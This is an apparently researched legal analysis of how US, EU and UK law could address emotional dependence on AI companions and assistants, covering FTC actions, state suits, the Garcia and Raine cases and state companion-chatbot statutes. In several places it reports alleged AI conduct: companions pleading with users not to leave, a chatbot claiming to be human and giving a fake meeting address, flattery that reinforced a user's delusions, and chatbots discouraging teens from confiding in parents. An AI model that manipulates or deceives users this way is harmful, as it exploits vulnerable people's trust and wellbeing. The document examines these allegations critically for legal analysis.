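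A deception case would work only if the company had made a relevant claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", but that describes the assistant's abilities, not the user's. A company that advertised its assistant as a way to become a better writer would be in roughly the same position as Lumos Labs, and would need evidence that people who used it became better writers.

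### What the Epic Games and Amazon cases established

The FTC's largest dark-pattern cases show that it can challenge a product's design as well as a company's statements about it. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million over unwanted purchases. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons let players buy items with a single press, even while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. It also alleged that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

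In September 2025, a few days into a trial over its Prime subscription, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their informed consent and had deliberately made it difficult to cancel. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. The case relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires sellers of online subscriptions to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges and, unlike Section 5, carries penalties for a first breach.

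Both cases concerned payments or subscriptions, not attachment. The FTC could point to charges that customers did not knowingly accept, whereas the man in the companion case agreed to his subscription and easily found the cancellation page. The Amazon case would be a much closer precedent if his companion appeared on that page and begged him to stay, because the plea would obstruct a decision about money. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, and the settlements do not bind other companies or the courts.

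A separate FTC complaint against Epic, which led to a $275 million penalty under COPPA, comes closer to dependence. The FTC alleged that it was unfair to turn on live voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers, because strangers had bullied and harassed them and exposed them to disturbing subjects such as suicide. Epic agreed to turn the chat off by default. The case shows that the FTC will allege psychological injury from a design choice when the users are young, but Epic settled, so no court tested the theory. The harm also came from other players rather than from playing too much.

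### The FTC's record on chatbots

In January 2025 the FTC sent the Department of Justice a complaint about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, saying the chatbot posed risks and harms to young users. The FTC did not publish the complaint. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman a few days later, opposed the referral, and no federal suit appears to have followed.

That same month, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that its maker, Luka, advertised health benefits it could not support, designed its companions to foster emotional dependence, and prompted people to buy premium features during intimate conversations. The complaint combined an easy deception claim with a much harder one about emotional dependence. The premium prompts might help connect the two, since a payment made under emotional pressure is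 closer to the injuries the FTC usually pursues. Anyone can file such a complaint, but the FTC doesn't have to act on it, and it does not appear to have brought a case against Luka.

Ferguson's FTC began with research. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without a specific enforcement purpose. Luka was not among the seven, although it makes one of the best-known companion apps.

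The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required companies to describe any features designed or likely to make chats materially longer or more frequent, and any link they had drawn between engagement and revenue. They also had to report how many minutes people spent each day, including figures for the 95th percentile, broken down by age. Those figures would help fill a research gap, since the OpenAI and MIT trial revealed little about very heavy use. Companies also had to report their tests for negative effects, as well as which safeguards they had considered but rejected, and why. For example, a company that had tested a gentler farewell and dropped it because people left sooner would have to explain that decision.

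The study is weaker on adults because its stated aim is to protect children and teenagers. In a February letter, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) urged the FTC to examine the effects of AI companions on older people at risk. They cited Mr Wongbandue, whose stroke had reduced his ability to focus. A companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address to meet at. The FTC could call that deceptive without a theory of dependence. The orders are also unlikely to produce much evidence about AI assistants, since they concern chatbots used as companions.

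The report had not yet been published in June 2026, when Ferguson told MLex (2026) that it would inform the agency's enforcement strategy but signalled that he would be cautious at first. The FTC does not appear to have published the report since, or to have brought or settled any case over dependence on a chatbot.

The FTC has opened a broader investigation of AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays reports by CBS and ABC that the inquiry began in the summer and concerns unfair or deceptive acts. By mid-October the FTC had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Nothing reported so far suggests that the agency is looking for evidence of dependence, though a broad demand for documents could produce some.

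### The state suits

State attorneys general have been much quicker to sue than the FTC. Every state has a consumer protection statute, and many allow penalties for a first violation. Florida's allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a company acts willfully if it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

| Suit | Filed | Main legal theory | Role of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
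| Utah against Snap | June 2025 | Unfair and deceptive practices, and privacy breaches | Utah alleges addiction among children, mostly from Snapchat's other features |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | January 2026 | Unfair and deceptive practices, and misuse of children's data | Mainly a means of manipulating children |
| Florida against OpenAI | June 2026 | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, negligence, product defects and public nuisance | Pleaded as an injury, including cognitive decline |
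| Eight states against OpenAI | October 2026 | False claims about safety | Mainly a means by which other harms occur |

Utah's allegations about My AI itself concern harmful advice to minors, inadequate testing and the collection of minors' data. Snap contests the suit. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI was the first by a state against a company whose main product is companion chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* suggests that other states could adapt Kentucky's legal theories under their own consumer and privacy laws. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended chats in November 2025, before Kentucky sued. That should help it resist an order to change the product, but it is no defence to claims about earlier conduct. Neither court appears to have decided whether attachment to a chatbot is itself an injury.

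### Florida's claim of cognitive decline

Florida's complaint goes furthest on dependence. It alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to imitate empathy and replace human relationships, because longer conversations supply training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions. One of its examples is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. He upgraded to a paid plan after the chatbot told him he needed one to develop his theory, so Florida can point to a financial loss as well as psychological harm.

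The complaint also alleges that relying on ChatGPT makes people worse at thinking. It cites the MIT essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues, a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, and a Brookings Institution report on children. It then applies the three-part unfairness test, asserting that the dangers are substantial, that they outweigh any benefits, and that consumers cannot avoid them because OpenAI does nothing to make them known.

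The evidence is too thin for such a broad claim. The complaint says that 83% of AI users in the MIT study could not remember a passage they had just written, but the ChatGPT group had only 18 people, and failing to quote an essay doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to write one. The Microsoft survey relied on workers' own reports of their effort. OpenAI could also argue that the risk is hardly hidden, because Florida's own footnotes cite a good deal of press coverage.

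The claim that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh *any* benefit is even harder to believe, since it would imply that people would be better off without ChatGPT. Florida would do better to focus on the lack of a warning. A judge would then weigh the harm of giving no warning against the small burden of adding one, instead of weighing ChatGPT's harm against all its benefits. Florida would still need evidence that the risk was real enough to warn about.

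Florida's standard for unfairness may be easier to meet than the FTC Act's. The complaint quotes a state Supreme Court decision under which a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. A court using that definition could give more weight to OpenAI's conduct and less to whether the harms outweighed the benefits. But the complaint also cites the stricter three-part test and alleges that OpenAI's conduct meets it.

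If the woman in the assistant case lived in Florida, only some of these allegations would cover her. The unfairness counts incorporate the material on cognitive decline and refer to users of all ages, but lost skill is not among the ten unfair practices they list. The closest are failure to warn and features that promote compulsive use, and she has never used the assistant compulsively. The deception count mentions cognitive decline only among the risks to children that OpenAI did not disclose.

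OpenAI replied that it was "committed to getting this right" (Benzinga, *Florida takes OpenAI to court claims ChatGPT endangers users*). It moved the case to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adopts further safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The motion also asks the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors. Neither request would help an adult who has come to depend on the current version.

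### Suing over safety claims instead

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia took a narrower route on 14 October, when each sued OpenAI in its own courts. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report by the newsletter Platformer, the states are relying on laws against selling a dangerous product and lying about it, rather than mainly on product liability.

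State attorneys general have a model in New Mexico's case against Meta. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. A judge added $567 million in August 2026. This approach suits dependence quite well because a state can compare a company's public statements with its internal research without proving why a particular user became attached. But the state must find a false or misleading statement, so a company that admitted its chatbot could be habit-forming would be much harder to sue this way, even if it did not change the design.

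According to published accounts of these suits, the states mostly present dependence as a cause of other injuries. Arizona comes closest to treating it as a harm in its own right, alleging that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. According to company figures reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. The average reveals little about the heaviest users. The second figure is a fair answer to claims about companionship, but not to Florida's claim that the loss of skill occurs in schoolwork.

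California followed in November with a suit that also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance (WTKR, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). These cases are at an early stage. Separately, 42 states led by New York are investigating the company, including whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use (ConsumerAffairs, *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*). That question is much closer to compulsive use than anything the FTC is known to be investigating about adults.

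The states may get more from a settlement than a court would order. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state for up to $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, before courts had decided whether each feature was unlawful. A similar agreement with an AI companion company could end the bedtime pleas for every user, at little cost to the company. But attorneys general have negotiated mainly over children, and an agreement limited to minors would not change the man's app.

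## Do AI companies owe their users a duty of care?

People harmed by a chatbot can also sue the company behind it themselves. Most of these suits are American and rely on general negligence and product liability rules that courts developed for things like cars and machinery. Courts have been fairly willing to let these claims proceed. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that the company behind Character.AI could owe its users a duty of care, and in 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she was addicted to their platforms. But a dependent user must also prove that the product caused an injury the law recognises, and neither person in the two test cases could easily do that.

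### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements. The company must have owed the user a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable company would. The breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be a kind of damage that courts compensate. If a company found in tests that its farewell messages kept distressed people awake, and used the messages anyway, that could well be a breach. A user would still lose if he would have stayed up regardless, or if his only harm was a few tired mornings.

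Under strict product liability, a company can be liable however careful it was. The claimant has to show that the product had an unsafe design or lacked an adequate warning, and that this injured him. In many American states he must also show that a safer design was feasible. But strict liability applies only to products, and courts generally do not treat services or ideas as products. They have rejected claims that the ideas in a violent video game or in *Dungeons & Dragons* books were defective products. Chatbots are hard to classify because they are software, like many products, but they deliver words.

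### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to her complaint, he became addicted to Character.AI within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the app's characters. A therapist who did not know about the app thought social media was causing his problems.

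In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Judges must assume at this stage that the alleged facts are true, so the court decided only that those facts would support a claim if she proved them.

Garcia first argued that the company owed her son a special duty because it controlled the app. The court found no authority for this, since earlier cases involved physical custody, such as a hospital's control over a patient. It relied instead on Florida's general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. Garcia alleged that the company released the app despite knowing its dangers. The rule is not limited to children, although a company may find it easier to foresee harm to a 14-year-old than to an adult.

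The court treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's design complaints included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and appearing to type. Her content complaints were about what the characters had said about sex and suicide. This distinction is hard to draw for emotional dependence. A chatbot's tendency to plead with departing users looks like a design choice, but each plea consists of words, and a company will argue that words are expression. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, but that reasoning could cover almost anything a chatbot writes.

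Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, cites the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending design-based analysis to AI. That puts a lot of weight on one trial judge's preliminary decision, which does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app had caused Sewell's death. (The judge also declined to decide at that stage whether the chatbot's output was protected speech, a defence that a later section covers.)

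### Raine and the later suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists claims for wrongful death, unfair competition, and defective design and failure to warn, the last two under both strict liability and negligence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence through its memory, humanlike manner, flattery, constant availability and efforts to prolong conversations. The research trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the claim about a humanlike manner better than the claim about memory.

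OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. In its answer to the complaint, it argued that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if the Raines prove that their son was dependent on ChatGPT, they will still have to show that the dependence contributed to his death.

Many of the later suits concern adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a summary of eight cases. Five are over deaths, and three of those who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. The family of Zane Shamblin, the 23-year-old, alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The living claimants include Allan Brooks, whose supposed mathematical breakthrough Florida cites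 in its own suit.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 of these suits and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). None appears to have reached trial. Four more private suits were filed in San Francisco on 14 October, and the lawyers expect them to join the same proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

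Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the claimants, says that design defects in ChatGPT created dependence and led users into delusions. Two of its clients in the October suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation caused psychosis, from which both are recovering. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Like the state suits, these cases mostly treat dependence as a step towards some other injury. Psychosis is a recognised illness, and a claimant who could show only that he relied too much on ChatGPT would have a much weaker case.

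OpenAI also disputes that it owes a duty when a user harms someone else. In a Florida suit over a mass shooting, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company would find it harder to call emotional dependence unforeseeable, since OpenAI has studied that risk with MIT.

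### The social-media verdicts

Lawsuits against social media companies are the best test so far of whether a product's design alone can make a company liable. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley. She blamed an addiction to social media, which began in her childhood, for making her mental health worse. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies have appealed, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

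Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. They won without establishing that the platforms were products, since the judge had rejected the product liability claims in 2023 but allowed claims for negligence. A chatbot user could also win on negligence, so the debate over whether chatbots are products may matter less than its prominence suggests.

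The jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in Kaley's problems, so the companies could be liable even if those problems also had other causes. The same standard would help someone who was lonely before he downloaded a companion app, though he would still have to show that the app made a real difference. In the next group of California trials, the two sides have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the claimants' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Lawyers for a companion company would look for similar evidence and might find it in the user's own chats.

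The verdict shows that a jury can find a company liable for its design, but an appeal court may disagree. The case also concerned harm that began in childhood. The New Mexico verdict against Meta, which came a day earlier (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026), is a weaker test of liability for design because the state also relied on the company's misleading statements about safety.

Damages could matter even to Meta and Google. Kaley's $6 million award is trivial to them, but thousands of similar suits are pending, and 2,000 awards of that size would total $12 billion. A smaller company might be unable to pay even a few.

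### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is still running the app while it looks for a buyer. It blamed high costs and potential liabilities from litigation. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures from 404 Media showing that the company spent $10 million a month on computing alone in 2025, while its subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license Character Technologies' intellectual property. That would cover little more than two months of those losses.

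A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims normally have to register them with the bankruptcy court and are paid only after creditors who hold security over the company's assets. Any family still waiting for settlement money would probably be in the same position. A buyer may be able to acquire the app without its old liabilities. Claimants can usually continue suing other defendants, such as Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not address how the court will treat the lawsuits.

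The pause does not stop governments from enforcing public safety and consumer laws, though they generally cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy. On 14 October, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The assets a buyer might want include users' conversations, in which some users told the app things they had told nobody else.

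### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether or not people pay for it. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Liability under the directive is strict. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the needs of its intended users. A company that sells companionship to lonely people should therefore expect a court to ask whether the product is safe for them. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so companies can still argue, as in *Garcia*, that the claim is really about words.

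In some respects, the rules on evidence favour claimants more than American law does. Someone with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company does not comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can also have it presumed, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. A user could use these rules to obtain the results of a company's own tests of farewell messages.

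The directive defines damage much more narrowly. It covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health", as well as some loss of property and data. The preamble refers to harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. Clinical depression could qualify, but loneliness and lapsed friendships do not. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual lists gambling and gaming disorders, but no disorder of chatbot use.

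The 1985 directive still governs products put on sale before the new one takes effect, and it leaves unclear whether software counts as a product. Many people's dependence began with a chatbot that was already on sale. However, a substantial modification can make an existing product count as a new one, and companies replace the models behind their chatbots so often that this problem should fade within a few years. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI and fault-based claims, so each country's own law still governs negligence.

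### Why British law leaves a gap

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and content harmful to children. But it mainly covers search engines, pornography providers and services where users can encounter one another's posts, so a chatbot that holds private conversations and does not search the web can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would not stop a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult to stay awake, because such a plea is legal.

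In June 2026 the government announced a further plan, which would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play and restrict "intimate functionalities" for them on other chatbots. The government has not clearly defined that phrase. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the plan refers to features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". That wording would not cover a chatbot that is merely affectionate.

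*Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) argues that rules limited to companion apps miss most of the problem. McStay and a colleague surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who had used an AI companion, and 78% of them used ChatGPT for it. Only about 5% gave romance or sex as a reason, while 7% were withdrawing into these relationships. He would regulate "emulated empathy", technology designed to appear to care, in general assistants as well as companion apps. That fits the evidence on how teenagers use chatbots, but the category is so broad that a polite apology could count. He recommends a technical standard written by a group he chaired.

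The Department for Education has already drafted more precise standards for AI products in schools. Under these standards, developers should not cultivate personal relationships with users, prolong use by design or have a chatbot write phrases such as "No one else will understand". The government could apply similar rules to companion apps, although a ban on cultivating personal relationships would outlaw the apps for adults who want that kind of relationship.

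Adults who sue for negligence in England face much the same difficulties as in America. English courts compensate recognised psychiatric illness but not ordinary distress. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a legal analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the law firm AWO. They tested four hypothetical scenarios and could not easily find an effective route to redress in any of them. In one, a wellbeing assistant fosters emotional dependence and misses a user's decline. Courts have not settled how much care an AI developer must take, and users struggle to obtain evidence of how a system behaved towards them. Smakman adds that overreliance may weaken a claim, because courts can expect users to have taken opportunities to limit their losses.

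Consumer law may offer adults more protection. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices. People can count as vulnerable under the Act because of their circumstances, which could include loneliness, but a practice generally still has to affect a decision about a product to be unfair.

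The Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 2023, may be a better model for regulating dependence. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and monitor the results. Under the regulator's guidance, bereavement, poor health and low confidence can all make a customer vulnerable, and its surveys suggest that about half of British adults have at least one such characteristic. The European Commission reasoned that loneliness could not be a listed vulnerability under the AI Act because anyone can experience it, whereas the Financial Conduct Authority concluded that firms should expect vulnerability and design for it.

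Under a duty like the UK's Consumer Duty for financial firms, an AI companion company would have to check whether its heaviest users were sleeping less or struggling to cancel, and respond if they were. The regulator would not need to prove why a particular user lost his friends. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a good outcome. A bank can see whether a customer is falling into debt, but a companion company cannot easily tell whether an hour of conversation did someone good. Customers cannot sue over a breach of the Consumer Duty itself. They can complain to a free ombudsman, but no such body exists for chatbots.

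### Should AI companies owe their users loyalty?

Some legal scholars want a more demanding duty. The law treats doctors and lawyers as fiduciaries, which means they must act in the interests of the people who trust them, even when they could earn more by doing otherwise. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argued in 2016 that online companies should owe comparable duties because they invite trust and know far more about their users than users know about them. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty that would stop companies from using personal data and product design against their users.

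The comparison with fiduciaries fits chatbots better than it fits social networks, because a chatbot gives individual advice and people confide in it as they might in a doctor. A duty of loyalty could also help users who cannot prove the injury that an ordinary negligence claim requires. Courts can order a disloyal fiduciary to give up its profits even if the other person has suffered no loss. A user whose companion app displayed pleas not to cancel might therefore recover his later subscription fees without showing that the app had made him ill.

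Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen set out the main objections in 2019. Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, which would conflict with a duty to users whenever harmful engagement was profitable. A vague promise of loyalty might also make a company look trustworthy while its business model stayed the same. The first objection is less serious than it sounds, because a legal duty to users would limit how directors pursue profit, as safety law already does. The second is harder to answer, since a company that earns more from longer conversations has a constant reason to interpret loyalty narrowly.

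A broad duty to serve users' best interests is also hard to apply to companionship. A doctor and patient usually agree that the aim is better health, but a man who pays for a friend who is always there has not asked the company to improve his social life. Such a duty would let the company, or a judge, decide how much companionship he should have. A narrower duty would be easier to defend if it only forbade the company from working against a wish he has expressed, such as to go to bed, in order to keep him as a customer. But this would do little for the woman in the assistant case, because her assistant already does what she asks.

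### Causation and damage in the two test cases

The kind of damage a person suffers often decides whether these laws can help.

| Damage | American negligence law | New EU directive | English negligence law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed psychiatric illness | Often covered, but some states require a physical impact or injury | Covered | Covered if the claimant meets further conditions |
| Loneliness or distress without a diagnosis | Rarely covered | Not covered | Not covered |
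| Subscription fees alone | Usually not covered | Not covered | Usually not covered |
| Weaker writing or judgement, without a medical condition | Doubtful | Not covered | Doubtful |

The man in the companion case could probably establish a duty under the approach in *Garcia*, at least in Florida. He also has decent evidence of a breach, because the company could easily leave out the pleas, as Flourish does. But he has no diagnosis, and courts do not normally award damages for lost friendships. He also lost money on subscription fees, but he would do better to pursue that loss under consumer law.

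A diagnosis of depression would give him recognised damage in all three systems, but he would still have to link it to the app. That can be difficult. In *Garcia*, even the boy's therapist attributed his decline to something else. An American jury might accept that the app was a substantial factor if the man's messages showed that the pleas kept him awake night after night. The trials described earlier would help him less. In the EU, the presumptions could make up for some missing technical evidence, but he would still need to show that a causal link was likely.

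The woman in the assistant case can more plausibly argue causation, because people who stop practising a skill can lose it. Her claim is weaker on almost every other point. She chose to hand over her writing, and she would struggle to identify a safer design, because an assistant that gave only guidance, like the tutor that Bastani and colleagues tested, would be useless to someone who wants a finished email.

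American courts have rejected similar claims against schools. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a young man who had finished high school reading at about the level of a ten-year-old sued for negligent teaching. A California appeal court dismissed the claim because it saw no workable standard of care for teaching and no clear way to establish what had caused his difficulties or whether they were a legal injury. If a school is not liable for failing to teach a student to read, a court is unlikely to hold an AI company liable because an adult user's writing has got worse.

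If a user's writing weakened because she relied on an AI assistant, and this cost her a promotion, her loss would be purely financial. Negligence law seldom compensates such losses unless the company had taken on a special responsibility towards her. A company that sold her a writing course might have done so, but one that provided a general assistant to draft whatever she asked for probably did not. Her position would change if the assistant's bad advice had led to an illness or physical injury, but she would then be suing over the advice rather than her dependence on the assistant.

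## What do American laws on companion chatbots require?

Consumer law and negligence law fit both test cases awkwardly, and some American states have passed laws specifically for chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve such states by September 2026. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to respond when someone mentions suicide. Most also require companies to protect children from emotional manipulation. The laws give adults much less protection, and none deals directly with the loss of skill or judgement.

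### New York's first law

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines the systems it covers as those "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". A system qualifies only if it remembers earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could therefore argue that even an affectionate chatbot is exempt if it never asks unprompted questions. The definition also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the makers of general assistants have a good argument that their products are exempt.

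The law imposes two duties, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces in full. A company must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. It must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (but no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. The law does not give users a right to sue.

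### California's SB 243

California's first law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This test depends on the chatbot's capabilities, whereas New York's depends on what the company designed it to do. California's exemption for productivity tools is also narrower than New York's, since it covers only bots used solely for listed purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT may well count as a companion chatbot in California, because it comforts people after a divorce as well as drafting emails.

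California's law places modest duties on companies towards adult users. A company must disclose that its chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including a referral to a crisis service, and publish the details. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, companies must also report their number of crisis referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, but they don't have to report how long people use the chatbot or how many try to stop.

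Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Such an injury should be easier to prove than the psychiatric illness that negligence claims often require. But none of the law's duties concerns how a chatbot keeps adults talking. A companion that discloses it is software could plead with an adult user not to go to bed and still comply with both states' laws.

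### The twelve states compared

The other ten states' laws came in 2026. All twelve laws require a crisis protocol for adults as well as children, but otherwise they differ a good deal. The table draws on Tobey and colleagues, the statutes themselves, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| State | In force from | General assistants covered? | AI notices for adults | Extra duties towards minors |
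|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Probably not | Up to once a day, and every three hours | None in this law, but a second law applies from January 2027 |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Arguably | If the chatbot could pass for human | Yes, and stricter from July 2027 |
| Hawaii | 2026 | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Every three hours | Yes, with a duty to estimate age |
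| Connecticut | 2027 | Yes | Every three hours | Yes, including a ban on offering certain chatbots |
| Georgia | 2027 | Arguably | Every three hours | Yes, with a limited duty to estimate age |
| Iowa | 2027 | Yes | Every three hours | Yes |
| Idaho and Nebraska | 2027 | Yes | Yes, but not every three hours | Yes |
| Oregon | 2027 | Probably not | If the chatbot could pass for human | Yes, including a rule on guilt-inducing goodbyes |
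| Rhode Island | 2027 | Arguably | Every three hours | None |
| Washington | 2027 | Arguably | Every three hours | Yes, including a list of manipulative techniques |

The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover general assistants most clearly, because they apply to chatbots that simulate human conversation, whether or not those chatbots simulate a relationship. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) covers only publicly accessible systems that "primarily" simulate human conversation.

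Some states also restrict what a chatbot may claim about itself. Washington requires companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Several states prohibit companions from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to dietitians and lawyers. At least eight other state laws deal solely with mental health chatbots. These rules help adults, because a regulator can act on a false professional title without proving that it affected anyone's decisions.

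Enforcement varies too. New York relies on its attorney general, while California, Oregon and Washington also let injured users sue. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), a user who wins receives at least $1,000 per violation, as in California.

### Bans on emotional manipulation

Oregon's law comes closest to describing the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied. When a minor wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete an account, the company must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from sending "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. The rule would apply to a companion that begged a 15-year-old not to log off at bedtime or delete her account.

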